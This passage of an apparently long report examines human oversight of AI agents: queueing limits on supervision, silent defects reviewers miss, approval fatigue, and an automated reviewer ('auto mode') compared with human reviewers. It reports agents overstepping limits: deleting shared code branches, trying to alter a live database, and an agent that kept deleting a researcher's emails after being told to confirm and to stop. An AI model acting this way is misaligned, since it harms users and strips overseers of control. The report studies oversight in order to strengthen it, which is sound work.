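With perfect timing, the six agents from the original formula would do five agents' worth of work, but with random timing they do four. The corrected formula, which includes the wait, supports a smaller team. For four agents the wait is 3.2 minutes, and the formula gives 25 ÷ 8.2 + 1, or about 4. For six agents the wait is 7.1 minutes and the formula gives only 3.1, so the manager can't serve all six promptly.

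Whether a manager should stop at four agents depends on how much delay matters. An idle aircraft is expensive, but an idle software agent costs very little, so a manager interested only in total output might accept ten. Going from six agents to ten adds 0.9 of an agent's work, but each request takes more than twice as long and the manager has almost no time for anything else. The extra agents make little sense if suppliers' quotes expire within the hour.

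According to the model, this manager would need about 25 agents for them to spend 80% of their time stopped, which is Anthropic's disputed figure. Few employees are likely to have run that many, so if the figure refers to session time, many of the agents were probably waiting for someone who was in a meeting or had gone home.

The calculation optimistically assumes that handling a request takes 5 minutes however many agents there are. One developer told Long and colleagues about returning to an agent and not remembering what it had been asked to do. If rereading the history raised the average to 7 minutes, the ceiling would fall from 5 agents to about 3.6.

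Longer-running agents may not help as much as the formula suggests either, because an agent that works for twice as long may also produce twice as much to check. If working time and checking time both double, the fan-out stays the same. Users are delegating bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

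### When an agent should ask

Agents can shorten the queue by finding some answers themselves. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows when this is worthwhile. In its main example, a procurement manager has several agents, each handling one purchase and missing one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time.

Time passes in equal periods. In each period, an agent can search old orders for the missing fact or do work that doesn't depend on it, such as calculating delivery costs. It can also send the manager a question. While the question is pending, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. A central controller makes all these choices for the team, including which question the manager answers next.

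The controller is designed to minimise the total expected cost. Each period a purchase remains unfinished adds to the cost, and urgent purchases add more. Searches, interruptions and the manager's answers also add to it.

Each failed search makes it more likely that the fact is not in the records, so searching again becomes less worthwhile. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact, and that one search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that also fails, the third has a 14% chance.

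Wang and colleagues found that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask its manager sooner than an idle agent should. An idle agent can search for the answer first without delaying anything else. If the agent has other work, such as calculating costs, searching delays that work, whereas it can keep working while a question waits with the manager. In one of their examples, giving the agent one extra unit of work raised the probability that the manager had to answer from 50% to 75%, and this was still the optimal policy. A low number of questions therefore doesn't reliably show that agents are using a person's attention well.

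It might seem natural to give each question a priority score based on its urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer. Wang and colleagues proved that no such score is always right, using three purchases:

| Purchase | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting and the manager is free, the manager should answer A first, which has an expected total cost of 6.100, against 6.135 for starting with B. Once C joins them, the manager should answer B first, at a cost of 7.360 against 7.650, even though A and B haven't changed. The order changes because C is certain to need the manager and B almost certain to, while A will probably find its own answer while the manager is dealing with B. A score calculated from each purchase alone would rank A and B the same way in both cases,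 so it would give the wrong order in one of them. Better urgency labels would help Anthropic's engineers, but even perfect labels would not always put the requests in the best order.

Finding the best plan exactly becomes impractical as tasks are added, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. The Pairwise Coordination Policy that Wang and colleagues propose solves only small problems exactly. It calculates the lowest cost of each task with the manager to itself, then the lowest cost of each pair of tasks that share the manager. The difference is the price of sharing:

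price for tasks 1 and 2 = cost of both sharing the manager − cost of 1 alone − cost of 2 alone

For example, suppose two tasks can only wait for the manager, who is available half the time. One adds a penalty of 4 per period of delay and the other adds 1. The task with the lower penalty goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the manager adds a penalty of 2. To estimate the total penalty for a team's work, the policy adds up the penalties for the single tasks and the extra penalties for all the pairs. In each period, it chooses the actions with the lowest immediate penalty plus estimated future penalty.

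In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy cost an average of 0.07% more than the optimum, and at most 1.87% more. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

A simpler policy, which plans for each task as if it had a manager to itself, achieves most of that advantage without the pairwise prices, coming within 1.24% of the optimum on average. The prices matter more in larger teams, saving 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

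Wang and colleagues also had agents running on GPT-6.1-sol choose suppliers in sets of four purchases, with a script playing the manager. When searching was expensive and the manager was available a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less than the simpler one, though the saving varied widely across the ten sets. When searching was still expensive but the manager was always available, the two policies cost the same, so careful coordination helps mainly when a person is hard to reach.

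The agents in this test made no mistakes, and in the model every answer is correct and no agent acts on a guess. One of the developers studied by Park and colleagues pointed out that real agents do guess. Real managers also tend to answer several questions in one sitting, whereas the model treats their availability in each period as independent of the last. The controller also needs a good estimate of that availability. When the estimate was too low, the cost in one simulated set was 10.3% above the optimum.

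### When every agent asks at once

Both the queueing model and the pairwise policy treat the agents' difficulties as unrelated, but a single event can make all the agents need help at once.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, where Waymo operates driverless taxis. Waymo described what happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Requests spiked and formed a backlog, and some cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

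A staffing level that is comfortable on an ordinary day can be far too low when every car has the same problem at once. This is relevant to supervising language-model agents, although Waymo's cars are not such agents and a team of people answers them. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller. After the power cut, it began giving the cars information about outages so that they could act more decisively.

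The purchasing department could have a similar problem if a shared supplier database went offline. Six agents that stopped together would take an average of 17.5 minutes to resume, compared with 12.1 when their requests are unrelated, and the last would take 30. If they all have the same question, the manager can avoid most of this delay by answering once for all six. That requires a system that groups the six requests as one problem, which a list sorted by arrival time would not do.

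### When the queue stays short

A growing queue shows that something is wrong, but an overloaded manager can keep the queue short by checking less. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues call this danger oversight saturation, where agents act too fast and in too great a volume for their overseers to keep up, and scrutiny becomes superficial. Each added agent increases the volume. Saturation can last a long time before an error gets through, so an organisation may not notice it.

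The fan-out formula can make an overloaded manager who rushes checks appear able to supervise more agents. If the manager cuts each 5-minute check to 1 minute, the formula gives 26 agents instead of 6. The interaction time in the formula has to be the time a proper check takes, which may be much longer than the recorded time. The number of requests people can get through is a separate question from how well they check agents' work and how repeated approval prompts wear down their attention.

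Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each person, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The organisation would track how long requests wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour, how long the reviewer looks at each, and how often the reviewer overrules an agent. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Automatic rules could handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, so that people can focus on novel or irreversible ones.

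These measures address the queue by either reducing the requests or adding to the time available for them. Finding the limit is difficult, and Reid and colleagues leave it to each organisation. A limit based on how fast reviewers currently work would be too high if they are already saturated.

### Tools that reduce the load

Software can help by giving the supervisor less to read. In *OrchVis*, a design by Zhou (2025), an orchestrator turns a request into goals and assigns them to specialist agents. For a trip, the goals might be a flight, a hotel and an itinerary. The user checks the goals before work starts and then sees progress on each one. The agents' individual steps stay hidden unless the user opens them.

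A separate component checks each result against conditions that software can test, such as a fare below $400. If the outbound flight clashes with an evening show, the system flags both goals, suggests repairs and pauses only the work they affect. The user can compare the predicted cost, progress and risk of each repair before choosing one.

Such a system could reduce the number of requests and the time each one takes. But *OrchVis* is only a design so far, and Zhou leaves user studies and benchmark tests to future work. The system would also help only with errors that break a stated condition. The check on a $400 fare cannot reveal that the traveller forgot to rule out overnight flights, and a traveller who sees the goal marked as met has no reason to look further.

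*ParallelPilot* has more evidence behind it. Long and colleagues based the tool on their interviews with developers. It plans which tasks can run in parallel, separates tasks that would change the same file, and records what each agent has done. A dashboard shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

Sixteen developers used the tool for one small software project and worked without it on a comparable one. Each project had six tasks and a 20-minute limit. Without the tool, the developers could still open several GitHub Copilot sessions and plan with the assistant's help. Long and colleagues varied which project and which condition came first.

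| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31, not a significant difference |

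Tasks completed per minute rose by 63%, while the peak number of agents rose by 41%, so part of the improvement probably came from fewer conflicts and less time spent stuck rather than from running more agents. Failure to notice was the main source of waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, and it was also one of the areas where the developers reported the largest improvements.

The comparison may understate the tool's benefit, because six of the eight developers who started with ParallelPilot said they applied what they learned from it when they later worked without it.

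However, the experiment left out much of a supervisor's job. The developers did not have to review code or merge the agents' changes into a shared version, and the researchers only lightly checked that each reported task matched a real change. Most participants were also fairly new to running agents in parallel, so experts with their own methods might gain less. The results show that a better display can help people keep about three agents busy for up to 20 minutes, but not that the same people could properly check three agents' work all day.

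The developers also did not rate themselves as significantly more successful at redirecting agents, or significantly more confident about doing so. One of the two who did not prefer the tool worried about giving up control and admitted to thinking less hard about the code. Long and colleagues suggest that future tools should pair the overview with a quick way to return to the code, because a developer can know that an agent has finished without knowing whether its work is right.

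## Do supervisors notice when agents are wrong?

Supervisors usually notice an agent's mistake when something visibly fails, such as a test of the agent's code. They often miss silent defects, which are errors that visible checks do not reveal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced silent defects. The programmers fixed only 28 of the 71 defects.

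Many organisations depend on people to check agents' work. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

### Why people miss machines' errors

Researchers were studying supervisors' failure to notice automation errors in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits decades before language-model agents existed. They usually describe it with the terms automation bias, complacency and the out-of-the-loop problem.

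Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking, using it in place of one's own search for evidence. For example, if an agent marks one supplier as cheapest, a purchasing manager may approve the order without opening the other quotes and never learn that the agent misread one of them.

Complacency is a decline in how closely someone monitors an automated system, often after it has worked well for a while. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Researchers had usually treated the two problems separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model, based on attention, to explain both.

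The out-of-the-loop problem appears when automation fails and a person has to take over work they have not been doing. They know less about its current state, so they respond more slowly or less well. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people using an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, for a navigation task. After the program failed, poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. The most likely cause was that people had shifted from working things out to passively receiving the program's conclusions. They lost less awareness when they had more control over the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation, which researchers had suggested as a way to keep operators involved.

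Telling people to concentrate harder is unlikely to solve these problems. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but a supervisor who answers a sudden call for help doesn't get that preparation.

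Bainbridge also described a contradiction in automating a decision because a computer makes it better than a person, and then asking a person to check the computer. The person cannot repeat the whole calculation in time, so they can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Coding agents often fail in ways that are hard to notice, because they keep revising their code until the tests pass, which leaves only the failures that the tests cannot detect.

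### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues studied 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills. Each person built six short functions with a coding agent. The agent's first version was correct for two functions, had a silent defect for two and failed visibly for two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each function had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, although they were warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

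One function added up members' charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. It passed the checks, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero. Nine of the 12 people who had this defect resolved it. Another function merged overlapping classes in a timetable, and the faulty version also merged classes that ran back to back. Only one of 12 people resolved that defect. Average confidence was above 4 out of 5 for both functions.

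Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second.

Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people believe they checked. Participants rated their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 after each task.
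- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running extra tests.
- Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

Participants often checked the work and reported high confidence without resolving the defect. They did at least some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to resolve the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. An organisation that asked reviewers whether they were sure, or recorded whether they ran any tests, would have learned little about which work was faulty.

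Thoroughness ratings were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. A person who generally gave high ratings was not reliably more thorough than one who gave low ratings.

### Where the checking broke down

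The researchers traced how far each person got with each silent defect.

| Furthest point reached | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one present | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
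| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the person never tested for any particular problem. When targeted checks did produce evidence of the defect, people recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. The main difficulty was therefore deciding what to test, rather than understanding the result.

Some participants let the agent decide which cases to check. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle unusual cases, and another ran tests that the agent had written. Relying on the agent's tests can work if the person understands what they cover. Otherwise, the person may not notice that the tests miss the same case as the code. A participant who did better noticed that the example provided never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and saw the function fail.

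Participants checked about as often in the second round as in the first, but more successfully. They produced evidence of the defect in 20 of 35 tasks, up from 15 of 36, and recognised it in 19 tasks, up from 11. The experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing their results from the effect of practice. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap. People at work rarely have that suspicion, so the first round may be closer to normal conditions. However, some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher.

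### Skill, time and recent failures

Supervisors with more programming skill resolved more silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. When an organisation chooses a supervisor, knowledge of the work itself therefore probably matters more than familiarity with the agents. That knowledge may fade if the agents do all the work, but a single session is too short to show this.

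Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the difference is time spent fixing the defect after finding it, so participants who missed it would not necessarily have succeeded with five more minutes. Successful participants spent 62% of their time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for unsuccessful ones. Measuring effort by keystrokes could therefore make careful reviewers look idle. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

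Seeing the agent fail may make people more alert for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

This result is weaker than it looks, because only six people had the correct task in between. Participants resolved about 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If their alertness had only worn off, their rate should have returned to about 40%, but it fell to 9%. The correct task may have made them more trusting than they were at the start, but with so few people, chance could also explain much of the drop.

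### Checking a long record of actions

The programmers could test a short function, but a person who asks an agent to research something on the web often has to judge the answer from a trace of the agent's actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies of this kind of checking, each with 12 participants.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI's standard trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza with two side dishes, believed the trace when it listed three items in the basket, although the browser showed only two.

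Some participants who seemed to miss an error had noticed it and decided to accept the work. One saw that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes and considered that good enough. This makes error detection harder to measure, because the person who sets the task can also lower the standard afterwards.

The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to evidence, and a list of requirements and assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the list. Each format was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process can still produce a wrong answer,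 for example when a purchasing agent collects three quotes and picks the cheapest but overlooks the delivery charge in one of them.

In the third study, the researchers added the list to the full trace. The list marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, stated the agent's assumptions, and linked each point to highlighted evidence. Twelve new participants judged four finished answers with the original design and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

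| Measure | Original trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The percentages correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each design. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the original trace and none with the redesign. The redesign may have helped people find errors faster, but the study had too few participants to rule out that it made no difference to speed.

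More worryingly, people using the redesigned trace were about as sure when they accepted a wrong answer as when they accepted a right one. With the original trace, they had been noticeably less sure of the wrong answers. A supervisor who rechecks answers only when in doubt would therefore have less reason to recheck the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the green check marks may have contributed. These appeared whenever the agent's trace described a requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

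### What developers do at work

Experiments give everyone a task and a reason to check the agent's work, whereas developers on the job decide for themselves how much to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. The developers set limits and standing instructions before a job, planned it with the agent, sometimes watched the agent work, and reviewed the result.

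The developers rarely watched agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because the developers had divided the work into small tasks that finished quickly. Some developers found that an agent that had gone off course seldom recovered when they corrected it, so they stopped it and started again with a better prompt.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, because reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors. Both experiments support the concern about reviewing outputs. But constant watching is difficult because, as Bainbridge described, people struggle to stay attentive when little goes wrong, and a competent agent can run for long periods without a problem. Reviewing the plan and checking at a few chosen points may be more realistic, although none of these studies compares that approach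 with continuous monitoring.

When reviewing finished work, the developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

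Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations to more work than anyone can inspect. That is fair, and some developers adjusted their checking to the stakes. One read every line of code for serious projects, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. But silent defects by definition pass the tests, and people who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects check least where they are least able to spot a mistake.

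One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. Matching answers are weaker evidence of correctness if the agents tend to go wrong on the same cases.

The interviews cannot show how often these shortcuts led developers to miss errors, because nobody checked the developers' work. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most participants had generous access to tools.

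How much people need to check also depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes results from READY, a method for measuring how much human oversight a system needs. Two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when working alone, but to reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A supervisor could review about a quarter less work by choosing the second system, provided they find the errors in the work they do review.

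### From one agent to several

Applying these findings to teams of agents requires an inference, because nobody in the studies had to follow an error from one agent's work into another's. Each programmer in the silent-defect experiment had one agent. Magentic-UI has several agents behind one interface, but people in the second and third studies judged one finished answer at a time.

Research on complacency gives reason to expect that supervisors will miss more mistakes when they oversee more agents, because they must divide their attention among them. In the purchasing department, the stock agent might confuse boxes of valves with single valves. The payment agent would then schedule a payment that matched the wrong quantity, and a manager who checked only the payment would find nothing wrong. But other agents might catch the mistake before the manager sees it.

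Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, provide rare evidence from a team with several agents. One scientist directed a lead agent and specialist agents that operated an X-ray instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and produced live charts. The team mapped films of tiny particles in three experiments totalling more than 50 hours. Afterwards, an AI system examined the complete messages and identified, for each correction, who had made the error, who had noticed it and who had fixed it.

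The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but caught other members' errors in 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three experiments. The lead agent did so in 18%, 25% and 22%, and also caught many of its own mistakes. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two team members.

The scientist and the agents tended to notice different things. In the third experiment, the team had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. The scientist saw on a chart that the measurements still fell on a 0.05 mm grid, and one of the specialists then found and corrected the fault in the code. Agents caught mistakes by the scientist, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

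This is encouraging for teams whose supervisor knows the subject and can see the results as well as the agents' reports. A purchasing manager could do something similar by comparing the supplier's order confirmation with the original request instead of reading the agents' account of the order.

But the percentages are shares of corrected errors, so they do not measure how many errors the team missed. A team that caught 50 of 60 errors could produce the same percentages as one that caught 50 of 500. To calculate a detection rate, researchers would need to know the total number of errors, for example by planting some. The study also covers only one scientist at one instrument. The audit is somewhat uncertain too, since a human annotator confirmed between 62% and 86% of the traced events in the samples they checked.

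## Does requiring human approval make agents safer?

Requiring approval makes agents safer only if the person can tell a dangerous request from a routine one, and people often fail to. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 13.6% of 1,053 people refused a clearly dangerous command. In a smaller experiment on everyday tasks such as booking travel, people refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions.

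### The case for asking first

A purchasing manager who refuses an order when the agent asks for approval before sending it loses nothing, but one who discovers the order afterwards depends on the supplier's goodwill. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after an irreversible step, the person has been notified but has no control.

Agents sometimes attempt harmful actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. In another, it tried to alter a live database. Reviewing the finished work would not catch every harmful action, because an agent can read a password file and still write correct code.

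Approval prompts also leave a record of what a person allowed. Such records are otherwise uncommon. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Answering prompts may also teach a new supervisor what an agent normally does, although this benefit is hard to measure.

A record of approvals shows that somebody clicked "allow", but not why. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. Software that learns permissions from past approvals could wrongly treat such approvals as evidence of trust.

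The software around the agent has to enforce the approval requirement, because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

### What experienced users do

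Many people turn approval prompts off as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted, and users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% among more experienced users.

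Auto-approval and interruptions can rise together because refusing an action and interrupting the agent are both ways to redirect it. A user who approves each action can redirect the agent by refusing one, and so has little need to interrupt. With approval prompts off, the user can redirect the agent before it stops only by interrupting. Anthropic concludes that experienced users may have moved from approving actions to monitoring them, and have not necessarily given up oversight.

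There are other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so part of the change may be people adjusting a setting. The analysis covered only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 had averaged several a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the beginning.

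Not every interruption catches a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had received enough help. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. That is fair, since an increase of four interruptions per hundred turns is small compared with a doubling of the sessions that run without any prompts.

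### What a high approval rate proves

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the approval rate alone cannot establish that. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, and someone who never read the prompts would approve 100%. Users who refuse 3% could be refusing all of the dangerous requests or none of them.

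In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than others for six of the seven types of action.

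Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Most of this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more problems and approve more actions. However, these figures are self-reported, and approving a harmless command without close review can be a sensible way to save attention.

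Some approval prompts also give even a fully alert reviewer too little information to decide whether to refuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

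### People against an automated reviewer

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. This feature, auto mode, uses a separate language model to check the agent's proposed actions. The agent can read files and edit those in the project without a check. For most other actions, a quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders any actions it flags. The checking model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

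Auto mode also checks the tasks that one agent gives another. A specialist agent receives the orchestrator's instruction as if it came from the user, so a task the user never wanted can look authorised. Checking the task at the handoff catches this while it is still possible to tell that the task came from the orchestrator.

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked with the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Auto mode judged the same commands.

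| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised that only to 89.6%, so the testers would have added very little as a second check.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many prompts. But each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain why about five in six people approved the command early in a session.

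The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so developers guarding a live database might do better. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably helped the automated reviewer. Anthropic had earlier tested a version of it on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. The same version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

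A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have used each for different work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

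Anthropic states that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but it gives figures for human reviewers only in these two comparisons. The other tests used deliberate attacks. In one series, the automated reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. In another, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded. These results give some indication of how well auto mode resists attack, but they don't show whether a person would have done worse.

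The company is describing its own product, and it benefits when customers can leave agents running for longer. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it acknowledged in an earlier article that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who carefully reviews every action before approving it. The experiment is good evidence that many people do not review that carefully, at least when they would not bear the consequences themselves.

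### When people did better

Yan found a smaller difference between automated and manual review in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 proposed actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In one group, every action needed the person's approval. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

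| Method | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model refers some actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so people in the first two groups made the final decision on each one. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people more careful. Fatigue may not have had time to develop, since people who approved everything spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per decision.

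The rules did not help much because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions the system referred to them. The group that had to review every action allowed only 40%. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment cannot confirm that. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group after the initial random assignment.

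These people may have refused far more than Anthropic's testers because their prompts described the consequences in plain language and because more than a third of the actions were unrequested, which often gave them a reason to refuse. Some approvals were reasonable. Of the people who approved every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which went beyond its instructions but posed little danger. The results suggest that readable prompts are worth trying, though neither experiment varied the wording to test whether it affects refusals.

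### A model of a tiring reviewer

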